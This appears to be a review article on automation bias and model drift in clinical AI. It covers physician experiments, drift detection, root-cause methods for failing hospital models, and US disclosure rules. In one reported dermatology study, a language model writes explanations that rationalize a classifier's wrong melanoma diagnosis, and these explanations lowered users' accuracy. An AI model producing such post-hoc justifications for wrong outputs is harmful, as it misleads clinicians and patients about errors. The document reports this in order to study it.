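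Physicians in the study imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. Both the disease and the drug were fictitious, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were in fact unrelated to how well the drug worked. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

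The first experiment had 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience. Whatever their label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the researchers took the difference, 50, as the correct rating for both groups. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
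|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: drug has no effect | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated far more of the patients labeled highly sensitive to the drug than of those labeled low-sensitivity, and rated the drug as more effective for them. In the first experiment, the drug worked, but they withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled low-sensitivity. About seven more of these patients would have recovered with it. In the second, the drug was useless, but the physicians believed the labels and concluded that it worked.

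The physicians' own decisions helped hide the AI's error in the first experiment. Because they treated more of the patients labeled highly sensitive, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. Anyone who compared only these overall rates would have thought the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in each group, 70% of whom recovered in both. This explanation does not work for the second experiment, where the ratings still differed by 20 points even though the expected recovery rate was 70% regardless of label or treatment.

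Chance also made the task harder. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only three of the patients labeled highly sensitive untreated, too few to judge how such patients would do without the drug, so even a careful physician could have reached a wrong estimate. But these errors would go in both directions and mostly cancel out across 105 physicians, whereas the average ratings differed by 18.5 points. In the second experiment, ratings could not go below zero, so chance would push the average above the correct answer, but only to 7 or 8 by a rough calculation.

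Physicians in the first experiment also said how reliable they thought the AI was and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI in general. Neither measure significantly predicted how often they gave the drug or how much the labels influenced that decision. On this evidence, a hospital could not identify the physicians most likely to follow a faulty system by asking them how much they trust AI.

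Vinas and colleagues acknowledge the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. In practice, doctors are usually right to follow an established classification unless they have strong evidence against it. This could justify their treatment decisions, at least at the start, but it is a weaker defense of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 results.

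The experiments also did not compare AI labels with labels from another source. An earlier study by the same team did not present the classification as an AI's, and it found the same pattern among internet users. People may therefore respond this way to any label that seems authoritative.

### Warning people about errors

An obvious remedy is to tell users that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments on 175 university students (average age 18.5) and 441 people from an online recruitment platform, rather than on clinicians. Participants played the role of clinicians and judged whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. The AI classified 50 of 60 pictures correctly. The ten it got wrong all had the same 60-to-40 split of colors, so its errors resembled a failure confined to one type of patient.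 The participants then classified more pictures without the AI.

The table shows how often they misclassified pictures of the type that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
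| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than people told nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the AI phase. They did not differ significantly from people told that 80% were correct. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced errors from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on. When the third experiment repeated this test with new participants, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Both groups with AI did far worse than people who never had it.

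Some participants kept repeating the AI's error after the researchers switched the AI off. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this effect because, in the third experiment, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

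The participants were surprisingly good at estimating how often the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had received no information about its accuracy put the error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%. They still misclassified 29% of the pictures on which it misled them, so knowing roughly how often a system fails is not enough to recognize which outputs are wrong. Estimating the error rate was also easier than it would be in a clinic, because anyone who looked carefully at a picture could see the correct answer at once.

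### What one clinician can notice

A clinician who isn't influenced by the AI at all still sees only a few relevant cases. Suppose a doctor sees ten patients a month who have a certain condition, and always finds out whether the AI missed it. If the AI's miss rate is m, the chance of two or more misses in a month is

1 − (1 − m)¹⁰ − 10 × m × (1 − m)⁹

This gives 26% at a miss rate of 10% and 62% at a miss rate of 20%.

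| Misses in a month | Chance at a 10% miss rate | Chance at a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 62% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 32% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 12% |

A doctor who became suspicious after every month with two misses would raise about three false alarms a year. Waiting for a month with three misses would reduce this to fewer than one a year. If the miss rate doubled, a month with three misses would come after about three months on average. That is reasonably fast for one person, but it requires the doctor to keep a written tally and apply the same rule every month.

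The hospital would also have to decide which doctors to believe. If each of 20 doctors reported a problem after seeing three misses in a month, at least one would report a problem in 77% of months even if the AI had not changed. The 20 doctors see 200 cases a month in total. A CUSUM chart of their pooled cases would detect the same change after about 46 cases, or roughly a week.

Most doctors have less information than this example assumes. If the doctor in the example learned the outcomes of only five of the ten patients, she would see two or more misses in 8% of months before the change and 26% after it. Some conditions are also much rarer. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. A radiologist who reads 400 screening exams a month would therefore see one or two cancers a month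 and take about six months to see ten.

Clinicians are more likely to notice a change in something that happens often. When prevalence fell from 10% to 2% in the earlier worked example, the share of correct alerts dropped from 47% to 14%. A clinician handling 30 alerts a month would find about four correct ones instead of 14, far outside the usual variation of two or three either way. A drop in that share from 15% to 10% would be much harder to spot, because the expected number of correct alerts would fall only from 4.5 to 3. The surge in alerts that the nurses in Michigan reported was easier to notice than either drop.

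### Objections to the experiments

None of these experiments involved real patients. In a clinic, a doctor who doubts the AI can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. Doctors may also be more careful when a mistake could hurt someone. But they are often tired or in a hurry, which makes a suggestion that saves time especially tempting. The Spanish study came closest to a real consultation, because the physicians could ask questions and request examinations. It did not find a significant effect of the wrong suggestions.

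The AI systems in the experiments also made far more errors than a hospital would accept. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the suggestions after the ten practice cases were wrong. In the British study, the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. The Pakistani trial and a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, each put errors into half of the recommendations for one group.

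Studies in which the AI is wrong unusually often exaggerate the total harm from automation bias. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 60 percentage points lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Their overall accuracy would therefore fall by 18 points if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but by only 1.2 points if 2% were. The harm also grows as a system deteriorates, because more of its suggestions are wrong.

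High error rates in studies may also make clinicians seem better at rejecting wrong outputs than they are in practice. Someone who sees a wrong suggestion in every third case has more reason to be on guard than someone who sees one a month. Wolfe points out that people who search images miss more targets when the targets are rare, and the same could be true of AI errors. That would make drift hard for clinicians to notice, because an error rate that doubles from 2% to 4% is still low.

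A large trial with real patients gives a more favorable picture of AI in use. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Slightly fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds with AI, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, and the trial established that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. This rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had let through many cancers that the AI missed. Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

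Automation bias therefore did not outweigh the benefits of a system that worked well. The trial did not test whether the radiologists would notice if the system deteriorated. Sánchez considers the evidence that relying on AI harms performance limited, because it comes from single studies or studies with weak designs. In one of these, doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the decline. If AI use did cause it, doctors may become less able to spot a failing system the longer they work with it.

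## Finding the cause of a failure

A labeled sample can confirm that a model has become less accurate, but the accuracy figure alone cannot show why.

### The order of investigation

A technical team can save work by starting with the causes that are easy to check and that can be mistaken for the others. If laboratory results arrive in the wrong unit, for example, the patients or the disease will appear to have changed in every later comparison.

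| Step | Information needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the data feed and variable mappings | The inputs as the model received them; the codes, units and formats it expects | IT department; vendor |
| Match the onset to a log of changes | Dated predictions; dates of software updates, new tests, new devices and new protocols | IT department; laboratory; clinical units; vendor |
| Compare subgroups, sites and devices | Outcomes, with the patient group, site and device for each prediction | IT department; clinical units |
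| Test for prevalence shift | Confirmed diagnoses; changes in referral and testing | Clinical unit; laboratory |
| Test for concept drift | Outcomes defined the same way in both periods; changes in treatment and guidelines | Clinical unit; coding staff |

No department holds all of this, and clinicians may have access to very little of it.

The team checks the data feed by counting how often each input is missing, comparing its range and units before and after the decline, and tracing a few patients' values from the laboratory or bedside monitor to the model. Finlayson and colleagues warn that even a routine update to record software can change the definition of a variable.

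A failure usually begins before the alarm. The CUSUM chart in the worked example took about nine weeks to detect a doubled miss rate. The usual estimate of when the change began is the last time the sum was at zero. A hospital change that happened around the time the failure began is weak evidence of the cause by itself, because a hospital that makes 50 relevant changes a year will make eight or nine in a typical nine-week period. The log should also include events outside the hospital. In New York, Noori and colleagues found that a model predicting whether patients would attend appointments did worse during severe weather.

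Comparing groups narrows down the possible causes. If accuracy fell on one scanner but not on the others, a new treatment is an unlikely explanation. If it fell everywhere on the same day, shared software is the most likely cause. The *dashi* software by Fernández-Narro and colleagues can compare data between sites as well as over time.

To test for prevalence shift, the team calculates what the positive predictive value should be at the new prevalence and compares it with the observed value. In the earlier example, the expected value was 14% after prevalence fell to 2%. If the hospital had observed 8% instead, something else would also have changed.

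The team checks for concept drift last because every other cause can look like it. They compare outcomes among patients with the same inputs before and after the decline, but a difference is weak evidence of concept drift unless the inputs and the outcome still mean the same thing. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* gives the example of sepsis, whose official definition changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure. The team also has to rule out that staff prevented the predicted events by acting on the alerts.

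### The intensive-care model and the new record software

The mortality model that failed after a switch from CareVue to MetaVision shows why an investigation should start with the data feed. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. For each year tested, the researchers retrained the models on data from all earlier years.

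The hospital changed its software in 2008, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. A model trained to use item 211 no longer received any heart rates, as if nobody had measured them, even though the new values were in the database under the new code.

Counting missing values would have exposed this as soon as the new records came in. The later steps alone would have misled the team. A drift test would have shown an enormous change in the inputs, and a test for concept drift might well have been positive too, because the model was now receiving similar inputs for very different patients.

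To deal with the codes, Nestor and colleagues sorted the 181 measurements into 68 clinical categories, so that codes 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. This also tested the diagnosis, since grouping the codes should remove most of the decline if they had caused it. The table shows the largest drop in AUROC from the first test year to any later year.

| Model | Separate codes | Grouped by meaning |
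|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the drop disappeared for three of the four models. The LSTM still lost 0.13, so the codes may not have been its only problem. Annual retraining with separate codes had not helped most of the models recover quickly, and GRU-D began to improve only after about two years of new data.

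The researchers could match the onset to the software change only because they had special permission to see the year of each stay. The public version of the database shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so its users cannot put patients in chronological order. The random forest with separate codes had an AUROC of 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years together, but it averaged 0.76 when they tested it year by year.

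Someone who knew the measurements had to define the categories. Grouping codes automatically by their text descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not fix the other two models.

### Running the same patients through two feeds

A feed can also have faults that counting missing values doesn't reveal. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) found such faults at the University of Michigan by obtaining the same patients' data twice. Their model predicted which inpatients would develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea. They had built it on a research database, which receives hospital records after a delay and some processing. In July 2020, they started running it silently on a live feed. A year later, they extracted the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database and ran the model on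 them again.

| Patients and data source | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in period, and the last two only in data source. The AUROC fell by 0.011 overall, because the passage of time raised it by 0.005 and the live feed lowered it by 0.016. The Brier score worsened mainly because of time, which accounted for 0.023 of the increase, while the feed accounted for 0.003. A team investigating why a model got worse therefore has to specify the measure. The AUROC result is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall change ran from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056.

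To find the fault, the researchers replaced one group of inputs at a time in the live data with the version from the research database. In the first months of the silent run, the AUROC was 0.769. Replacing the medication history raised it to 0.787, current medications to 0.774, and the patient's location in the hospital to 0.772. No other group added more than 0.001. Replacing inputs was more informative than counting differences, because 77% of the model's 8,070 inputs differed between the two sources at least once, and most of those differences hardly mattered.

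Some causes were ordinary programming faults. For example, the two systems received the same location codes but processed them differently. Others came from how hospitals keep records. Doctors often cancel or change medication orders, so an order can look different a month later. The live system had also failed to run on ten days, partly because of a fault in the admissions feed. Of the 46 patients whose risk scores differed by more than 0.5 between the two sources, 41 had stays that included many of those days.

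A hospital can use this method only if it keeps the live inputs or can reconstruct them. The IT department would have to supply both versions, and the vendor would have to allow a rerun of the model.

### Splitting a drop among several causes

The team often finds more than one change and wants to know how much each contributed. For example, a model's sensitivity might fall from 88% to 78% while a hospital is introducing a new scanner.

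| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the condition scanned on the new scanner | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity on the old scanner | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity on the new scanner | 80% | 70% |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88% | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78% |

To separate the two changes, the team calculates what would have happened if only the mix of scanners had changed:

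0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80 = 84%

The change in mix therefore accounts for four points (88 to 84). The other six (84 to 78) were lost because the model reads the new scanner's images less accurately. If the team could restore sensitivity on that scanner to 80%, the hospital would regain those six points.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the worse reading is counted first, it accounts for only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, because few patients were on the new scanner at the time, and the change in mix accounts for the other eight. Four of the ten points arise only because both changes happened, and the order determines which cause they are assigned to. Averaging over the two orders gives six points for the mix and four for the reading. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain fairly among players. Counting the change in mix first is more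 useful for deciding whether to repair the model's reading of the new images, because it gives the gain the hospital can expect from the repair.

Estimating these figures reliably also takes many confirmed cases. With 100 in each period, the fall from 80% to 70% on the new scanner would be based on 20 cases before and 60 after. That difference would have a standard deviation of 11 points from chance alone. With 1,000 cases in each period, it would be 3.4 points.

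Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, apply the same logic to models with many inputs. If Z₀(x) is the average error for patients with inputs x in the old setting and Z₁(x) the average error for such patients in the new one, then

change in average error = (average Z₀ over new patients − average Z₀ over old patients) + average of (Z₁ − Z₀) over new patients

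One method splits a change in a model's performance into two parts, the effect of covariate shift and the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The second is concept drift if the change in the relation is real. The method looks for subgroups in which either part exceeds a tolerance, then searches for the inputs that could explain it.

Researchers tested the method on a readmission model that lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. In a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients, accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both parts of the loss. A variable that contributes to both parts may have changed its meaning, so the researchers checked how each hospital had extracted the visit counts and found that the methods differed. After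 they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

The method is less useful with small datasets because it lists an input as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, and small datasets can rule out very few inputs. With 8,000 simulated patients from each setting, it detected a harmful change in the inputs 94% of the time, but a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcome only 56% of the time.

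What counts as a change in mix also depends on what the hospital records. Suppose half of the new scanner's exams now use updated software, with a sensitivity of 60%, while the rest are still at 80%. The average is 70%, as in the example. If the records include the software version, the six points belong to a type of exam that did not exist before, so there are no earlier results on it for comparison. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore uses three categories: harder cases that were common in training, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training.

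*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a loss of performance among several causes. The method estimates the model's performance under every combination of changed and unchanged causes by giving more weight to patients in the original data who resemble the new ones. The researchers tested it on intensive-care data by training a mortality model on hospitals in the American Midwest and applying it to hospitals in the South. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, of which the method attributed 0.0108, or 29.5%, to age. The researchers knew that age was one of the causes because they had removed many older patients from the training data themselves. When they added older patients back, the loss of performance shrank by 37%, which roughly agrees with the method's estimate. The correct shares for the other causes were unknown, so the test could not check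 those estimates.

### Automatic identification of the type of shift

The methods above need outcomes from both periods, but Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure for medical images that identifies the type of shift without new labels. It combines their two drift tests, one on the model's outputs and one on image representations.

If either test finds a change, the software estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resamples the reference images to match it, and repeats the comparison. If the representations no longer differ, the software reports a prevalence shift. If they still differ, the images themselves must have changed. In that case, if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, the software reports both a prevalence shift and a covariate shift. Otherwise, it reports only a covariate shift.

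In the earlier example, a rise in flagged patients could have been caused by either a prevalence of 20% or a new scanner. The procedure would build a reference set in which 20% of patients have the condition. If the scanner were the cause, the new images should still look different from that set.

The researchers tested the procedure on simulated changes in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They used no more than 2,000 reference images for X-rays and retinas and 1,000 reference exams for mammography.

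| Actual shift | New images | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 exams for mammography) | 89% |
| Prevalence together with patients' sex, scanner or image source | 1,000 | 85% |

Combined shifts were hardest in one of the X-ray datasets, where the procedure recognized 75% of changes that involved both sex and prevalence.

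Even when the procedure correctly identifies the type of shift, much of the investigation remains. The procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both are covariate shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding data on devices and patients to tell them apart. The procedure also has no category for concept drift, and the experiments by Badea and colleagues imply that a shift it identifies may be harmless.

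### What causal diagrams add

A causal diagram shows which things in a hospital influence which others. For the melanoma classifier that reacted to violet ink, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* draws one path from the disease to the look of the skin to the photograph, and another from the clinic's habits to the ink to the photograph. The first path should be the same everywhere, but the second varies by clinic. The diagram therefore suggests removing the ink to see whether the prediction changes.

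The paper also describes a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs differ and give more weight to patients from the first hospital who resemble those at the second, but this hardly helps. The model fails because the hospitals use different monitors. If the second hospital's monitor reads heart rate ten beats per minute too high, a patient with a true rate of 85 is recorded as 95. The reweighting then matches him with patients from the first hospital whose hearts did beat 95 times a minute and who were probably sicker. A diagram with separate entries for the true and recorded heart rates would have pointed to the monitor.

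Data alone is often not enough to identify the cause of a failure. For example, suppose the records used to show 200 events among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and now show 120 in a similar group. At least four explanations could account for the drop.

| What happened | Who would know |
|---|---|
| A new treatment prevents 40% of the events | Clinical unit |
| Coders no longer record 40% of the events | Coding staff |
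| The hospital now admits less frail patients, and the records do not include frailty | Clinical unit |
| Staff respond to the predictions and prevent 40% of the events | Clinical unit; prediction log |

To choose between the explanations, the team needs other information, such as a second review of the notes to find unrecorded events. A larger sample would only make the figure of 120 more precise. The right repair depends on the cause, because lowering all the predicted risks would be reasonable after a new treatment but would hide real events if the coding were at fault.

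Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example of the problem, in which two different changes cause exactly the same loss of performance. In one scenario, the input causes the outcome and the input changes. In the other, the outcome causes the input and the outcome changes. In general, no method can work out the direction of cause from such records alone, so someone has to know how the hospital produced the data. Zhang and colleagues treated tumor images as the cause of their labels because pathologists had labeled them by eye. That would have been wrong if the labels had come from a later event, such as a death from cancer.

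The main weakness of the approach is its dependence on the diagram. Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that the diagram is correct and that the data include every variable in it. *A Causal Framework* acknowledges that diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in workflow or professional norms may be hard to represent in a diagram.

A team can miss the cause of a failure when it lies in how doctors prescribe. One example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia within two years, using donepezil prescriptions as one of its inputs. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only once symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there indicates high risk. Others prescribe it at the first signs. If a clinic switched from late to early prescribing, the model would overestimate the risk of its newly treated patients. Nothing would be wrong with the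 laboratory results or the software, and the IT department would see only that prescriptions had gone up, so the team would have to ask the doctors why.

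## Whether clinicians can identify the cause

In the donepezil example, only the doctors could have told the investigators that their clinic had started prescribing the drug earlier. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson and colleagues, asks much more of clinicians. For each of its 14 questions about possible changes, it assigns one task to the hospital's AI governance committee and another to frontline clinicians, usually to "flag" something.

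### What the letter asks clinicians to report

To identify the cause of a failure, a clinician has to notice the change, connect it to the model and rule out other explanations. The table lists likely answers for six of the letter's requests, based on how hospitals usually work.

| What clinicians should report | Could they see it? | Would they connect it with the model? | Could they rule out other causes? |
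|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment or ways of collecting data | Usually, in their own unit | Only if they know the model uses those data | Rarely, without results for each device |
| New note templates or diagnostic codes | Templates yes, codes often not, because coders may assign them after discharge | Only if they know the model reads them | Rarely |
| Errors in how an update maps variables | Hardly ever | Hardly ever | No, because someone has to trace the values |
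| Unfamiliar kinds of patients | Yes, unless the change is gradual | Possibly, if they know whom the model was tested on | Rarely, without results for each group |
| Predicted risks that are too high or too low | Only if they track outcomes | Yes | No |
| Changes in practice, such as new order sets | Yes, often before anyone else | Only if they know the model uses orders | Partly, since they know the date and the reason |

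Clinicians know best how their own practice has changed, but they may not realize that these changes can affect a model's output. A doctor who adds a blood test to the admission bundle has little reason to suspect that ordering the test could raise a patient's risk score, whatever the result.

Bedside staff cannot report a mapping error if the screen shows only a score. When the intensive-care model stopped receiving heart rates, a nurse would still have seen a normal heart rate in the patient's record. If the tool had listed the values behind each score, the nurse could have noticed that the heart rate was missing.

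The letter also asks clinicians to flag models that overpredict risk because treatment has improved. Suppose a doctor sees 40 patients a month with a predicted risk of 20%, and a new treatment has cut their true risk to 12%. She would see about five events a month instead of eight, but even if the predictions were right, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of 2.5. Over six months she would see about 29 events instead of 48, a shortfall of three standard deviations. She would need half a year and a written tally to be reasonably sure that the predictions were too high, and she still wouldn't know whether the cause was the treatment, a change in coding or the staff's own response to the scores.

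Finlayson and colleagues expect clinicians to share this work with others. They make the committee responsible for monitoring accuracy and calibration, and they recommend a multidisciplinary root-cause analysis if a model behaves differently after a major software update. They mostly ask clinicians for observations, which can help an investigation even if the clinician's explanation is wrong.

### What users can find out about a model

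A doctor who notices an unfamiliar kind of patient can judge whether the difference might affect the model only if she knows whom the developers tested it on. For an FDA-authorized device, she can check the public summary, but it often omits the test patients' demographics. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found no bias assessment for 91.3% of devices.

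Newer summaries are somewhat better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices that the agency authorized in 2024 and found that 15.5% of their summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. Without those figures, a clinician who thinks a device misses too many cases cannot tell whether it has deteriorated or always missed that many. Only 16.7% reported a plan for later changes to the model, so the summaries would rarely help a clinician who suspects that an update caused the problem.

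A separate US rule covers predictive tools that come with certified health record software. The US health department intended it to give clinical users consistent, baseline information for judging an algorithm's validity, fairness and safety (HHS, 2023). Developers must provide detailed "source attributes", which officials also call an AI model card (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compares these cards to nutrition labels. The requirement took effect at the beginning of 2025 (Healthcare Dive).

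The requirement to provide these cards will soon end. On October 28, 2026, ONC, the office that certifies health record software, published a final rule called HTI-5. The rule removes the requirements for source attributes and for managing the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The change takes effect on December 28, and developers still have to provide the cards until then. After that, hospitals that want the same information will have to negotiate for it. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their contracts.

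TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

According to National Law Review's summary, ONC's reason was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. This is plausible, since a busy doctor is unlikely to look up how a score was validated. But developers bear the cost of producing the cards, which may bias their reports, and the reports are not evidence of whether clinicians who read a card would understand it. A card can also be valuable even if few clinicians use it at the bedside, because a governance committee might read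 it once on behalf of a thousand doctors.

Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that the FDA's summaries may be full of technical and procedural detail yet give readers little they can use. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Even a perfect model card would not cover recent changes at the hospital, because it describes the model as its developers built and tested it. If the card lists troponin as an input, the laboratory manager who is about to replace the troponin test needs to read it most.

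### Heat maps and biased models

Some tools display an explanation with each prediction. For images, this is often a heat map, in which colors mark the areas that most influenced the model. In principle, a clinician could see from the explanation that the model is relying on the wrong information.

Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomized study that *JAMA* published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high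 likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have lowered accuracy slightly or prevented more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the biased models.

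Some heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density in patients over 80. To identify the bias from such a map, a clinician would have had to work out that the model was using bone density to estimate age, and age to predict pneumonia. A heat map shows which areas of an image affected the prediction, but not how the model used them. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which are very few to spot a pattern from.

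Jabbour and colleagues measured how accurately clinicians diagnosed the patients. A clinician who recognized the age bias would have scored the same as one who rejected the prediction for another reason, so the study does not show how many understood what was wrong.

Later studies also give little reason to rely on heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

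Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Of these, 88% agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. When the researchers showed them false diagnoses with various explanations, half of the physicians still trusted the AI.

Written explanations have a different weakness. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to classify skin conditions and a language model to explain the results. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the language model described features of the mole that fitted melanoma. Its explanation was generated to support the classifier's answer, so it could not have revealed a shortcut in the classifier. Among 623 members of the public, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 21.1 percentage points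 with these explanations and by 14.6 points without any.

Xu and colleagues found that 153 primary care physicians benefited from the AI and resisted its errors, even when shown written explanations. However, the physicians had to name the condition themselves, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. A wrong prediction therefore could not lower their accuracy much, and the result may not apply to diagnoses that doctors usually get right.

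### Shortcuts that users did not expect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether explanations expose a shortcut. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked them to assess models that identified dog breeds. Some of the models relied on an artificial cue that the researchers had added to the training images. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups of participants knew about the possible cues.

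| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed users | Flawed model, uninformed users | Flawed model, informed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. Heat maps and concept scores made uninformed users somewhat more doubtful about the flawed model, but only informed users who saw concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chose beforehand, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, so they work only if someone already suspects the tag. The participants weren't clinicians and the task involved dog breeds, but nothing suggests that medical training would make an unfamiliar cue easier to see in a heat map.

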